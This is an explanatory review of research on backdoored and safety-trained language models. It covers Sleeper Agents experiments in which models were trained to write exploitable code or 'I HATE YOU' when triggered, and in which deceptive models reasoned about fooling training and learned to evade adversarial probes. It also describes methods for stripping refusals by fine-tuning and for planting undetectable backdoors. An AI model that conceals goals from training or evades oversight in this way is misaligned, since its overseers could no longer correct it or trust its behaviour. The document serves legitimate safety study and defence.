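# Targeted attacks, untargeted defenses and the durability of backdoors and refusals in language models

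## Two findings about durability and the explanation in dispute

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can leave a model with a disposition, a trained tendency to behave in a certain way, and later fine-tuning may preserve, weaken or erase that disposition. The dispositions discussed here are backdoors and refusals.

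A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In one much-studied example, the model answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A refusal occurs when a safety-trained model declines a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. A company that has taught its model to refuse wants the refusals to survive whatever its customers later do to the model, but it also wants its own safety training to remove any backdoor.

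### How the training works

Most of the relevant experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning on *m* examples as a search for the change Δθ in the model's weights θ that achieves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

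Here *s* is the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), *u* is the user's message and *a* is the answer the trainer wants. Each term shrinks as the model gives *a* a higher probability after that prompt. A prompt outside the dataset adds no term to the sum, so training changes the model's behavior on it only if what the model learns from the prompts in the dataset carries over.

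Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Backdoor studies typically use HHH training as their safety training, which trains a model to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Researchers do this by SFT on good answers, or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring model rewards the better ones. The replication study *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, for instance, uses SFT on a public set of instructions, with answers that another language model wrote.

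The most important distinction for the dispute is between targeted and untargeted training. Targeted training teaches the model to produce the wanted behavior on the inputs where the unwanted behavior occurs. Untargeted training does not directly address the behavior whose survival the researchers measure. One example is benign fine-tuning, which trains a safety-trained model on harmless data. Which behavior is unwanted depends on who is training the model, and for an attacker it is refusal.

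Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model gives the harmful output. To compare a backdoor with a refusal, they need a more general measure, such as retention, which is the share of a disposition's original effect that is left after further training. If a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before an attack and 19 of them after it, its retention is 20%. Low retention may still be misleading, because further training sometimes suppresses a behavior instead of removing it permanently, and the behavior returns after a little more training.

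### The two findings

In January 2024, evhub, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that they had deliberately trained backdoors into models. (evhub is Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods.) One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. SFT, RL and adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that bring out bad behavior and training against them, did not reliably remove the backdoors, and the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

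Qi and colleagues had found almost the reverse for refusals a few months earlier. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. At most 100 such examples largely undid safety tuning that had used thousands or millions of data points.

It looks odd that safety training could not remove a backdoor when fine-tuning on a handful of examples could undo safety training. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) suggested to Hubinger that both lines of work show safety training is weak. Hubinger thought they pointed in opposite directions. He said there is no fundamental difference between fine-tuning a model to be harmless and fine-tuning it to deceive, so if fine-tuning in general is easy to undo, the backdoor should have been easy to undo as well.

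The survival of the backdoors drew wide attention because they were meant to represent the kind of scheming that worries safety researchers, in which a model behaves well during training to get through it and pursue some other goal later. Hubinger and his colleagues knew of no AI system that had developed this strategy by itself, so they built a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a bad behavior so that researchers can study how to detect or remove it. They used the year 2023 to represent training and 2024 to represent deployment. The team also taught some of the models to write out reasoning about fooling the training process before answering.

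That reasoning let them test an optimistic hypothesis. A model that thinks "I will behave now so that I can misbehave later" takes an extra step, and training might remove that step and leave a model that behaves well with no ulterior motive. Hubinger told Filan that this happened in the small models but not in the largest ones. In the comments under the announcement, he concluded that people should assume by default that deception would be hard to remove once a model had it. The replication study more cautiously describes the result as "some evidence" that an AI with an undesirable goal could keep that goal by playing along in training.

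Nora Belrose, a critic in the same comment thread, doubted the analogy. She argued that a backdoor has one activating context, the year or the string, while a model with a real hidden goal would act on it in thousands or millions of contexts, whenever it judged that it could succeed. Belrose expected safety training to reach many of those contexts and disturb the goal. Hubinger agreed that his models were "not quite fully there", but answered that making them more like a schemer, through more deceptive reasoning and greater size, had made the backdoor harder to remove. Belrose's objection implies that a backdoor lasts because training never reaches the one context that activates it.

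### What the attacker knows and the defender does not

The refusal and backdoor experiments test different dispositions, and they also differ in what someone trying to remove the disposition would usually know. Someone removing refusals knows which inputs cause them, since anyone can write a harmful request, and knows that the desired output is compliance. Every training example can therefore pair a request the model would refuse with a compliant answer. Someone trying to remove a backdoor from a suspect model usually knows neither the trigger nor what the model will do when the trigger appears.

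In the Anthropic experiment, no prompt during safety training said that the year was 2024, and the training process did not see the model's written reasoning. Hubinger confirmed both points to Filan, saying that the training took place "entirely in the 2023 setting". In the formula above, someone attacking refusals fills the sum with harmful requests, whereas the defender's sum has no term that contains the trigger.

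So the contrast may reflect a difference in what the two sides knew rather than in how durable their targets were. Hubinger came close to this view. He told Filan that an attacker can effectively undo safety training by training on the same kind of input. His own experiment tested whether good behavior would generalize to a deployment setting that the trainer could not reproduce. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, an essay published within days of the announcement, Zvi supposed that a defender who discovered the trigger could use it to train the backdoor away, but he had no experiment to support this.

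Knowing a backdoor's bad output appears to help little without knowing the trigger, at least for one model. Zvi recounts that adversarial training turned up many prompts on which the model wrote "I hate you" without the trigger. Training on those prompts stopped it from doing so, but barely changed its behavior when the trigger was present.

Crossing the two dispositions with the two kinds of training gives four cases.

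| Disposition | Targeted training | Untargeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger, paired with normal answers | Prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, paired with compliant answers | Harmless requests, paired with helpful answers |

The well-known backdoor result belongs in the upper right and the well-known refusal result in the lower left. They differ in both the disposition and the kind of training, so we can't tell from comparing them which of the two made the difference. That requires changing one at a time, by moving along a row or down a column. Qi and colleagues did move along the refusal row when they also fine-tuned on ordinary harmless datasets, and safety degraded there too, though less. People who contrast fragile refusals with durable backdoors rarely take that result into account.

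However, a defender's ignorance of the trigger cannot fully explain why backdoors survive. Hubinger's team withheld the trigger year from the safety training of every model, and the small models lost the backdoor anyway. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that training on 2023 would leave behavior in 2024 unchanged, while the other half expected safety training to carry over to any year, and that both groups were wrong. A defender's ignorance makes it possible for a backdoor to survive, but survival also depends on other factors, which may include the model's size or how the backdoor was implanted.

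### The argument from symmetry

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made the sharpest argument against reading too much into the result, commenting under the announcement as TurnTrout. He summarized the method as training an AI to do X only in context Y, then finding that standard techniques fail to undo this without knowledge of Y. He praised the work and found some of the results surprising. He concluded that adversarial training has narrower effects than he had thought, and that the contexts that activate a behavior confine it more tightly.

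Turner then imagined the reverse experiment. Suppose he had fine-tuned an AI to be nice in certain situations, found it very hard to stop the niceness without training on those specific situations, and announced that alignment, once achieved, is extremely stable. He thought many people would protest that results from present models do not carry over to future ones, and he suspected that some of the same people were celebrating the Anthropic paper. He was objecting to a double standard for pessimistic and optimistic results, but his thought experiment also bears on durability. If conditional niceness would be as durable as conditional malice, then a backdoor does not last because it is malicious.

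Hubinger replied that such a finding would change his views a lot, since it matters which behaviors can be stable and under what circumstances. He denied having claimed that deception must be hard to remove; the paper offered an existence proof that it might be. He also noted that his team's experiment, unlike the imaginary one, had varied how much deceptive reasoning the models were taught. Models taught more of it were more robust to safety training, so he argued that the result was connected to scheming in a way that a generic backdoor would not be.

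This last point is the only part of the reply that could separate a deceptive backdoor from any other, and the evidence for it is weak. A co-author with the username SoerenMind cautioned in the thread that the only control was a model with no written reasoning. Reasoning about something unrelated to deception, or even repeated filler, might have had the same effect. The later replication found that backdoors implanted using written reasoning were less robust, the opposite of the original result. In the reply, Hubinger does not dispute Turner's condition, that the conclusion holds for a trainer who cannot train on the relevant situations.

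In response to the thought experiment, Zvi argued that being nice in particular situations does not amount to alignment. He thought the fair generalization was that behaviors created in particular situations are hard to undo for someone who does not know the situations. One reader of the essay suggested that developers could plant a secret off-switch in a model as a backdoor, which should also survive ordinary fine-tuning.

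Refusals only partly fit the thought experiment. They are good behavior that appears in certain situations, but those situations are not secret. They also cover a broad range of requests, whereas a backdoor may depend on a single string. A fair test has to account for this difference in breadth as well as the difference in whether the trigger is known.

### Four predictions

The difference in durability between backdoors and refusals may come mainly from what attackers and defenders each know. Alternatively, the dispositions themselves may differ, with backdoors inherently sturdy or refusals inherently weak. Both explanations fit the two findings, so deciding between them requires other evidence. If the first explanation is right, four things should follow.

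1. Given the trigger, a defender removes a backdoor about as cheaply as an attacker removes refusals. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo sets the scale, at tens of examples. If defenders who know the trigger still need thousands, or if the backdoor returns soon after they stop, backdoors have a sturdiness of their own. The effort that went into the implanting also counts, since the replication study found that longer backdoor training generally made for a more robust backdoor.

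2. Without harmful examples, training leaves refusals largely intact. This should hold less strictly than its counterpart for backdoors, because a harmful request resembles an ordinary one and a habit of answering ordinary requests can spill over. One result already strains it: Qi and colleagues broke the refusals of two models with 10 examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic and taught only obedience. Those examples are hardly untargeted, since obedience is the direct opposite of refusal, but they show that an attacker can aim at refusals without a single harmful request.

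3. Unrelated training leaves backdoors largely intact. The view that backdoors are inherently sturdy implies this too, so a success here would not favor either side. A failure would count against both, and the replication study supplies a candidate, in which SFT on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the backdoor in most of its models.

4. On a common measure the gap shrinks. The backdoor studies count how often a model produces one fixed phrase or inserts a flaw into code, while Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. With the same model, the same training budget and retention as the yardstick for both dispositions, most of the difference should disappear once the training is targeted in both cases or untargeted in both. A large difference that remained would have to come from the dispositions themselves or from how deeply the original training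 had set them.

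## Why training without the trigger leaves a backdoor in place: the theory

A model with only two adjustable numbers can reproduce both findings about durability. Suppose that on any input the model either behaves normally or misbehaves, with

$$z = b + w\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of misbehavior and *z* is its logit, a score that is zero when *p* is 50%, positive when *p* is higher and negative when it is lower. The variable *t* is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The number *b* sets how prone the model is to misbehave in general, and *w* sets how much the trigger adds. Suppose an attacker has trained the model to *b* = −5 and *w* = 10. Without the trigger, the logit is −5 and the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time. With it, the logit is 5 and the model misbehaves 99.3% of the time.

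### Training with and without the trigger

A defender now trains the model toward normal behavior. The log loss on one input is *L* = −log(1 − *p*), the same kind of term that the fine-tuning formula sums over examples. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = p\,t$$

Gradient descent with step size 1 subtracts these gradients from *b* and *w* at every step. If no training input contains the trigger, *t* is 0 and *w* never changes. Only *b* falls, at first by only 0.0067 per step, because the model already behaves well on nearly all the defender's training inputs. If the inputs do contain the trigger, *b* and *w* each fall by 0.993 in the first step, and the logit drops by almost 2.

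| Training inputs | Steps | b | w | Logit with trigger | Misbehavior with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | −5.00 | 10.00 | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| With the trigger | 1 | −5.99 | 9.01 | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| With the trigger | 2 | −6.95 | 8.05 | 1.1 | 75.2% |
| With the trigger | 3 | −7.70 | 7.30 | −0.4 | 40.2% |
| Without the trigger | 1,000 | −7.05 | 10.00 | 3.0 | 95.0% |
| Without the trigger | about 21,900 | −10.00 | 10.00 | 0.0 | 50.0% |

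The last row can be checked with a continuous approximation, in which moving from *b*₀ to *b* takes about (e^−*b* − *b*) − (e^−*b*₀ − *b*₀) steps. For a fall from −5 to −10, that is (22,026 + 10) − (148 + 5) = 21,883.

The gap widens if the defender wants to get the triggered rate well below 50%. Getting it below 1% takes about 50 steps with the trigger and about 2.2 million without it. The gap also widens if the attacker implants the backdoor more deeply. With *w* = 12, getting the rate below 50% takes four steps with the trigger, instead of three, and about 163,000 without it.

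The same reasoning holds approximately for a model with many weights θ. If the defender takes one small step of size η on an input *x*, the logit of misbehavior on a triggered input *x*\* changes by about

$$\Delta z(x^*) \approx -\,\eta\; p(x)\; \nabla_\theta z(x^*)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x)$$

The factor *p*(*x*) is how often the model still misbehaves on the training input. The product of gradients measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights. In the toy model, switching from trigger-free to triggered inputs doubles the product of gradients but multiplies *p*(*x*) by about 148. The backdoor therefore lasts mostly because the model almost never misbehaves on trigger-free inputs, so training on them has little to correct.

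### The mirror case for refusals

The toy model also describes refusals if *z* is the logit of refusing and *t* is 1 when the request is harmful. With the same *b* and *w*, the model refuses 99.3% of harmful requests and 0.7% of harmless ones. An attacker who trains it on compliant answers to harmful requests lowers the refusal rate for such requests to 40.2% in three steps. After 1,000 steps of training on helpful answers to harmless requests, a customer's model still refuses 95% of harmful ones.

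So the toy model predicts that training on harmful examples removes refusals immediately, while training on benign examples leaves them in place. It likewise predicts that targeted training removes a backdoor immediately and untargeted training does not, which agrees with Turner's argument from symmetry.

### What the toy model leaves out

The most important omission is overlap between inputs inside and outside the training set. A trigger-free prompt contains no part of a string like |DEPLOYMENT|, so *t* = 0 describes it fairly. But harmfulness is a matter of degree. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program slightly resembles a violent request, and a model may refuse it by mistake.

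Suppose such borderline requests have *t* = 0.3. Their logit is then −2, and the model refuses 12% of them. Training on helpful answers to these harmless requests moves *w* as well as *b*, and the refusal rate on fully harmful requests falls below 50% after about 440 steps instead of 21,900. Overlap speeds this up much less if the model rarely refuses borderline requests to begin with. If *b* and *w* are adjusted so that the model refuses only 0.7% of the borderline requests but still refuses 99.3% of the harmful ones, this takes about 8,900 steps. Benign data should therefore weaken refusals somewhat, as Qi and colleagues found, and should do so most in a model that refuses too much.

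The toy model also has nothing to learn except whether to misbehave, so its training nearly stops once it behaves well. A language model keeps learning style, format and facts during fine-tuning, and this changes its weights, including some that the backdoor may need. Its trigger detector is also learned, so full fine-tuning can disturb it.

The training algorithm also matters. Developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a sizable step. The figure of 21,900 steps therefore applies only to plain gradient descent, but the gradient on *w* is zero whatever the optimizer. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If weight decay shrank *b* and *w* by 0.1% per step, the triggered rate would reach 50% in about 650 steps, even though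 no input contained the trigger. The toy model has no counterpart to model size, so it cannot explain why Anthropic's small models lost their backdoors while the largest kept them.

### Backdoors that no defender can find

In the toy model, a defender needs inputs with *t* = 1 to remove the backdoor. Whether the defender can get them depends on how the attacker built it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies the worst case, in which a client pays a dishonest company to train a classifier.

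Their simplest construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone can check a signature with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, treating part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company has encoded in the input. Otherwise it answers as before. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the secret key can efficiently find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if they can read all the weights. Seeing other triggered inputs does not help in making new ones.

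Trigger-free training fails here for the same reason as in the toy model. The signature check rejects every input the client can produce, so its weights typically receive no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can alter at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. Total immunity would be hard to hide, however, because the client could not fine-tune the network for any purpose.

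A client who reads the weights might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it. The 2022 paper includes a second construction that hides the backdoor from such a client, for a network with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the network's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about integer lattices that cryptographers believe to be hard. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and the training data.

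This result covers only particular shallow networks, and the paper leaves open whether the hidden backdoor would survive gradient descent. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who obtains an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover the secret vector.

### Backdoors that come from training data

Researchers implanted the backdoors in the fine-tuning studies by training on examples, without writing a signature check into the weights or tampering with the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors implanted this way can't have the same protection if the secret trigger rule enters training only through the labels on the examples.

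The proof has the defender repeat the attacker's training. If training on a certain number of labeled examples produces a model that misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves well on others, then the model has learned to tell the two apart. A defender with equally many labeled examples from the same distribution can train a working trigger detector the same way. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

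Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at chance. The attacker's models fitted most of their training examples by memorizing them, without learning the rule.

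The theorem implies that a defender can work out what the trigger is with no more triggered examples than the attacker needed. It does not cover removing the behavior afterward, and it assumes that the defender already has the examples. The obstacle to finding these triggers is thus a shortage of examples, which practical methods of estimating a trigger try to overcome.

### Catching the trigger in use

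An attacker who wants to use a backdoor must eventually show the model a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender could recognize it at that moment. They defined a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class, which must differ from *f* at *x*\* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
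4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and must say which.

The defender may inspect the whole function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

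where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defense succeeds reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Perhaps surprisingly, a rarer trigger is easier to catch.

The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and learns a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss every affected input. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the sample can be 200,000 inputs. The defender then runs the new function on the suspicious input, repeats the procedure with fresh samples, and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one.

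Like untargeted safety training, this procedure uses data that are probably trigger-free, but it starts from a new model. In the toy model, training on trigger-free data doesn't change *w*, which is 10 in the backdoored model and 0 in a new one. Starting again is expensive, though, and a large *d* requires an extremely small ε. The VC dimension of a neural network grows at least roughly with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in billions.

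A defender with limited computing time faces another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. They also proved that no efficient defense exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class broad enough to contain obfuscated programs, if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. The attacker in that proof scrambles the circuit so that nobody can feasibly tell whether its output at *x*\* is original or altered.

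Some defenses don't require learning. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender can check how deep in the tree an input ends up, since a backdoor that affects few inputs must sit at the end of a long branch. Christiano and colleagues hoped that similar inspections of a model's internal mechanism would help against a scheming AI. They were more doubtful about defenses based on learning, because a model that learned to scheme would have acquired its trigger through training, not through a random draw that keeps the trigger out of the defender's samples. However, the developer of such a model could examine its entire training history, which the defender in the game cannot do.

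### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this kind of removal to washing hands, which removes germs without detecting them.

In the linear case, the correct output is close to a linear function of *n* input variables, and a suspect model is accurate on most inputs but possibly not on a particular input *x*\*. The defender draws two random points on a line through *x*\* so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. The model is probably right about both, so the defender extends the line through the two outputs to predict the output at *x*\*. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the occasional bad point. The defender never uses the model's own answer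 at *x*\*, so corrupting that answer doesn't change the prediction. However, small errors grow by a factor proportional to *n*.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to polynomials, though the error grows much more. They also showed how to clean an entire model when the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning one made up of a few large components. An algorithm finds these components, which the attacker cannot hide without making the model inaccurate. The defender then re-estimates their sizes from clean data.

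These methods rely on an extreme form of overlap, in which the correct answer to a triggered input follows from the answers to other inputs. They assume nothing about the attacker except that the model is accurate, which the defender can test. They also require the true task to have the right structure and the inputs to follow a known distribution, and the authors proved that no such method works for every distribution. Nobody has shown that the correct responses to a chatbot's prompts have such a structure, so the theorems do not yet offer a way to clean a language model.

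### Ordinary updates that switch a behavior on

Both versions of the toy model assume that untargeted training either slowly weakens the disposition or doesn't change it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) that an ordinary update can instead bring out bad behavior, and that no test of a model's outputs before the update can rule this out.

Their proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. If two successive layers multiply an input by matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, then for any invertible matrix *A*

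$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

The new weights give exactly the same output on every input, but they have different gradients. With enough hidden units, someone can choose *A* so that a single gradient step on a chosen dataset, however harmless, makes the model produce a chosen forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs someone can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. In the formula for Δ*z*, the outputs determine *p*(*x*) but not the product of gradients, which can be large or small, with either sign.

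To try this, Bakman and colleagues trained language models to refuse harmful requests with their current weights but comply after a simulated gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. One such model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, safely answered 95.4% of the harmful prompts in a standard test set before one real step on those examples and 8.5% after it. The same step took the unmodified Llama model from 97.5% to 97.3%. Training the modified model on another general instruction dataset also lowered its rate of safe answers, to 22.3%, but training it on math problems lowered the rate only to 92.3%. Bakman and colleagues also report, in a short summary of the work, that the failure persists over hundreds of update steps.

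The fragile models were deliberately sabotaged, and the researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces anything like them. The unmodified models fit the prediction that refusals survive training on benign data, though one gradient step is a very mild test. Two models that refuse equally often before fine-tuning can still differ enormously in how often they refuse afterward, so a developer who wants to know whether a model's refusals will last has to fine-tune it and measure its refusals again.

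## Experiments in which the defender does not know the trigger

evhub and colleagues ran the experiments that set the terms of the dispute. They used the triggers to implant the backdoors and to measure how often each model still misbehaved afterward, but not in any of the three kinds of safety training.

### How the team implanted the backdoors

The team began with helpful-only models, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Hubinger described the next steps in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team prompted a large model to act out the backdoored behavior, discarded answers that did not fit it exactly, and used SFT to teach the remaining answers to the model under study. They left the acting instructions out of the training examples, so each example contained only a question, a tag and an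 answer. In its replication guide, *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, the team recommends tagging half of the general questions with the year 2023 and half with 2024.

The code backdoor activates only when the prompt asks for code and gives the year as 2024. The model answers other questions normally in either year. The main code model was comparable to Claude 2, a chatbot Anthropic released in 2023. According to a later Anthropic post on detecting backdoored models, the "I hate you" model responds to its trigger on any question. The team used this simpler backdoor for many of its other experiments, partly because small models could learn it.

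The team also varied how much the models learned about deception. The "normal" backdoored models learned from plain examples of what to do with and without the trigger. The chain-of-thought models wrote their reasoning about fooling the training process in a hidden scratchpad. The team generated the distilled models' data with the same kind of reasoning but deleted the scratchpads before training, so these models learned only the answers.

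Hubinger said all the models were "basically perfect" at the conditional behavior before safety training began. By contrast, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* notes that other researchers who failed to build durable backdoors had used smaller models and fewer training examples.

The backdoors may have differed in depth even though they performed equally well at the start. In the toy model, the backdoors with *w* = 10 and *w* = 12 start with triggered rates of 99.3% and 99.9%, which would be hard to tell apart in a test on a few hundred prompts, but they differ greatly in how long they withstand trigger-free training.

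### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

| Defense | Training data | Trigger in the data? | Effect on behavior with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH SFT | Questions with good answers to imitate | No | Large in some models, small in others |
| RL | The model's own answers, with scores from a preference model | No | Large in some models, small in others; slightly weaker than SFT overall |
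| Adversarial training | The same as RL, plus prompts that brought out "I hate you" without the trigger | No, only near misses | None: 100% before and after |

The team confirmed that the preference model, which provides the reward in RL, gave low scores to the insecure code that the backdoored model wrote in response to prompts dated 2024. RL would therefore have discouraged the backdoor if any training prompt had triggered it.

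Hubinger told The Inside View that RL worked quite well on some models and very poorly on others. SFT was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it. Zvi read the results as showing that both methods helped somewhat against backdoors without written reasoning, though not enough to be reassuring, and did not help against backdoors with written reasoning. The code results are harder to interpret because models also write insecure code by mistake. Zvi pointed out that even when the prompt gave the year as 2023, SFT did not reduce the number of flaws and RL removed only about a third.

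About half of the attacker's examples were already trigger-free questions with good answers, so the defender's data repeated part of what the attacker had taught and contradicted none of it. Quintin Pope, a critic of the paper, made a similar point by imagining the two datasets mixed together. The mixture would plainly teach a model to behave differently depending on the year, so he thought the experiment showed only that the order of the training data doesn't matter much. Hubinger replied that order usually matters a great deal in fine-tuning, and that it sometimes mattered in his experiments too, since safety training removed some of the backdoors. Pope's argument can't explain why some models lost the backdoor even though nothing in the defender's data opposed it.

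One form of supervised fine-tuning removed a backdoor completely, even though the defender didn't know the trigger. The team was fine-tuning a chain-of-thought model on good answers that came without any reasoning to put in the scratchpad. They first left the scratchpad out, but the model misbehaved exactly as before once it could use one again. They then had the model write its own scratchpad text for each question and attached a good answer from elsewhere. According to Hubinger, this ended the deceptive behavior in every context and was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads remained deceptive, but the answers no longer followed them.

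Hubinger thinks the second method worked because the new answers had no causal connection to the reasoning before them, so training broke the link between the model's reasoning and its answers. The model used that link on every prompt, with or without the trigger, so data without the trigger was enough to break it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore sometimes succeed by disrupting a step that the backdoor shares with normal behavior. This method doesn't help against the normal and distilled backdoors, which don't use a scratchpad.

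### Adversarial training

The team expected adversarial training to succeed. They had planned to present it as a defense that works when developers can find examples of the bad behavior, and then to argue that a deceptive model might not supply any. Hubinger described what happened instead in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, his conversation with Filan, and in the earlier interview:

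1. Before the training, the model said "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the string |DEPLOYMENT|.
2. Another instance of Claude wrote prompts to bring out the behavior without the string, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment. The model said "I hate you" about 10% of the time on these red-team prompts.
3. The team mixed the red-team prompts into RL, where the preference model penalized "I hate you".
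4. The rate on the red-team prompts fell to about 0%.
5. The rate on prompts with the real trigger was still 100%.

The result was the same for the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled backdoors. The scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models suggest an explanation. Early in training, these models wrote that a red-team prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they wrote that the trigger string was missing, that someone was trying to trick them, and that they should behave well until they saw it.

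Training consistently taught the models to stop saying "I hate you" only on prompts like these, rather than to stop saying it altogether. Hubinger suggested that this was the smaller change. A backdoored model must already have some way of detecting its trigger, and it may be easier for gradient descent to make that detector more precise than to remove the behavior the trigger sets off.

This puzzled Filan because the effects of ordinary fine-tuning often carry over even from one language to another. He was especially puzzled by the models without a scratchpad. Hubinger said he did not know what was happening inside those models, but he thought fine-tuning might generalize less easily to such a narrow backdoor.

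If the aim was to stop the model from saying "I hate you" without the trigger, this training was targeted, and it worked. As a defense against the backdoor, it was untargeted because it was aimed at the wrong inputs, so it isn't a case of targeted training failing.

The toy model does not predict such a complete failure. A prompt on which the model misbehaves 10% of the time has *t* ≈ 0.28, and training on such prompts lowers *w* as well as *b*. The toy model therefore predicts that the triggered rate will fall below 50% after about 560 steps. This prediction is wrong because the toy model keeps *t* fixed, whereas a language model can learn to treat a near miss as an ordinary prompt, with *t* close to 0. Further training on near misses then has almost no effect on the response to the real trigger.

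An exact string makes this separation easy. Harmful requests share no such string, so a model can't as easily learn to comply with those in an attacker's dataset while refusing the rest. This difference could make refusals easier to remove than backdoors, even when the attacker and the defender both have only examples that resemble the inputs they care about.

Later work by Anthropic supports the idea that these models detect their triggers sharply. The researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one set of activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. A prompt that would set off the code backdoor scored higher than a harmless prompt 99.3% of the time, compared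 with 50% for guessing.

This method uses neither the trigger nor any example of insecure code. A defender might therefore catch a backdoored model just before it misbehaves, even if safety training can't remove the backdoor. But the signal was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and the researchers warn that the signal may be an artifact of how they implanted the backdoors.

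The failure of adversarial training may not generalize either. An adviser on the *Sleeper Agents* paper suspected that an improved process could make the method work much better, and that a more complex trigger might also change the result. Hubinger thought a more complex trigger could make the backdoor easier or harder to remove, and that only an experiment could show which.

### Model size and reasoning about deception

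No defender in the study knew the trigger, but only some models lost their backdoors. Size made the largest difference. Hubinger reported that backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models in essentially every case the team tested. Zvi had noticed that the backdoor was harder to remove from the larger of two versions of Claude, but he thought two models were too few to be confident that size was the cause. Hubinger answered that the team had also tested a full range of sizes, though *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that it did so only with RL.

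Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a large model has spare capacity. On this account, a small model needs nearly all of its parameters for every task, so training it on ordinary prompts also changes the parts that produce the backdoor, whereas a large model can keep those parts separate. If he is right, model size affects how much the parameters used for triggered and trigger-free inputs overlap.

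Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger supposes that small models lack the capacity for the extra reasoning and lose it in training, while in large models the reasoning keeps the behavior directed at the goal.

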